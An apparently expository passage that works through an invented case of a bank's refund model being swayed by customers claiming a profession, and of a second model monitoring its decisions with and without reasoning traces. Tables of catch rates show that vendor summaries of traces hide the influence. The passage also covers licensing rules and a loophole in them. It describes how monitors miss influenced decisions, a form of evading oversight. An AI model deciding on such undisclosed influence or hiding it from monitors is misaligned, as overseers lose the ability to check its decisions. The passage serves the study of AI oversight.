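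For an invented example closer to live monitoring, suppose a bank uses a language model to settle disputed card payments of up to 200 dollars. It worries that the model gives refunds too easily to customers who say they are lawyers or police officers. It runs 600 old disputes with and without such a claim and finds that the claim changed the decision in 60 of them. A second model then tries to identify those 60:

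| What the monitor sees | Influenced decisions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 24 of 60 | 27 of 540 |
| Actions and the raw trace | 45 of 60 | 27 of 540 |
| Actions and the vendor's summary of the trace | 25 of 60 | 27 of 540 |

The bank could fill in the statement like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Hold flagged refunds until staff have reviewed them |
| Property | Behavioural monitorability of decisions changed by a claimed profession |
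| Scope | One version of the model, 600 randomly chosen disputes of up to 200 dollars |
| Access | Actions and raw traces (Tier II), with vendor summaries (Tier III) tested separately |
| Baseline | The same monitor without the trace |
| Model → trace | Assumed; altering the activations could test it |
| Trace → decision | Assumed; editing what the trace says about the profession could test it |
| Raw trace and actions → monitor | Supported: 45 caught, against 24 without the trace |
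| Summary and actions → monitor | Unsupported: 25 caught, against 24 without the trace |
| Licensed | Holding flagged refunds for review |
| Conditionally licensed | Telling a customer that the trace shows why the model decided as it did |
| Not licensed | Using the vendor's summaries in place of the raw traces |

The bank can't assume an unflagged refund is sound, because the monitor missed a quarter of the influenced decisions. As with hidden objectives, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the behaviour is. If one in a hundred real decisions is influenced, instead of the one in ten in the test, only about 13 percent of flagged refunds will have been influenced.

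The conditional licence in this example shows a flaw in Li and colleagues' rules, which count a link as unsupported even if the test was inconclusive. If the bank tested the link from model to trace and got an unclear result, it would lose the licence, but it can keep the licence by never running the test. The statement has to say how someone could test each assumption, but it doesn't have to set a deadline for the test.

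An auditor could remove this incentive by treating an inconclusive test like an assumption and letting conditional licences expire after a fixed period. When the reasons are given to customers, the auditor should not accept conditional licences, because customers have almost no way to find out that a reason is false.
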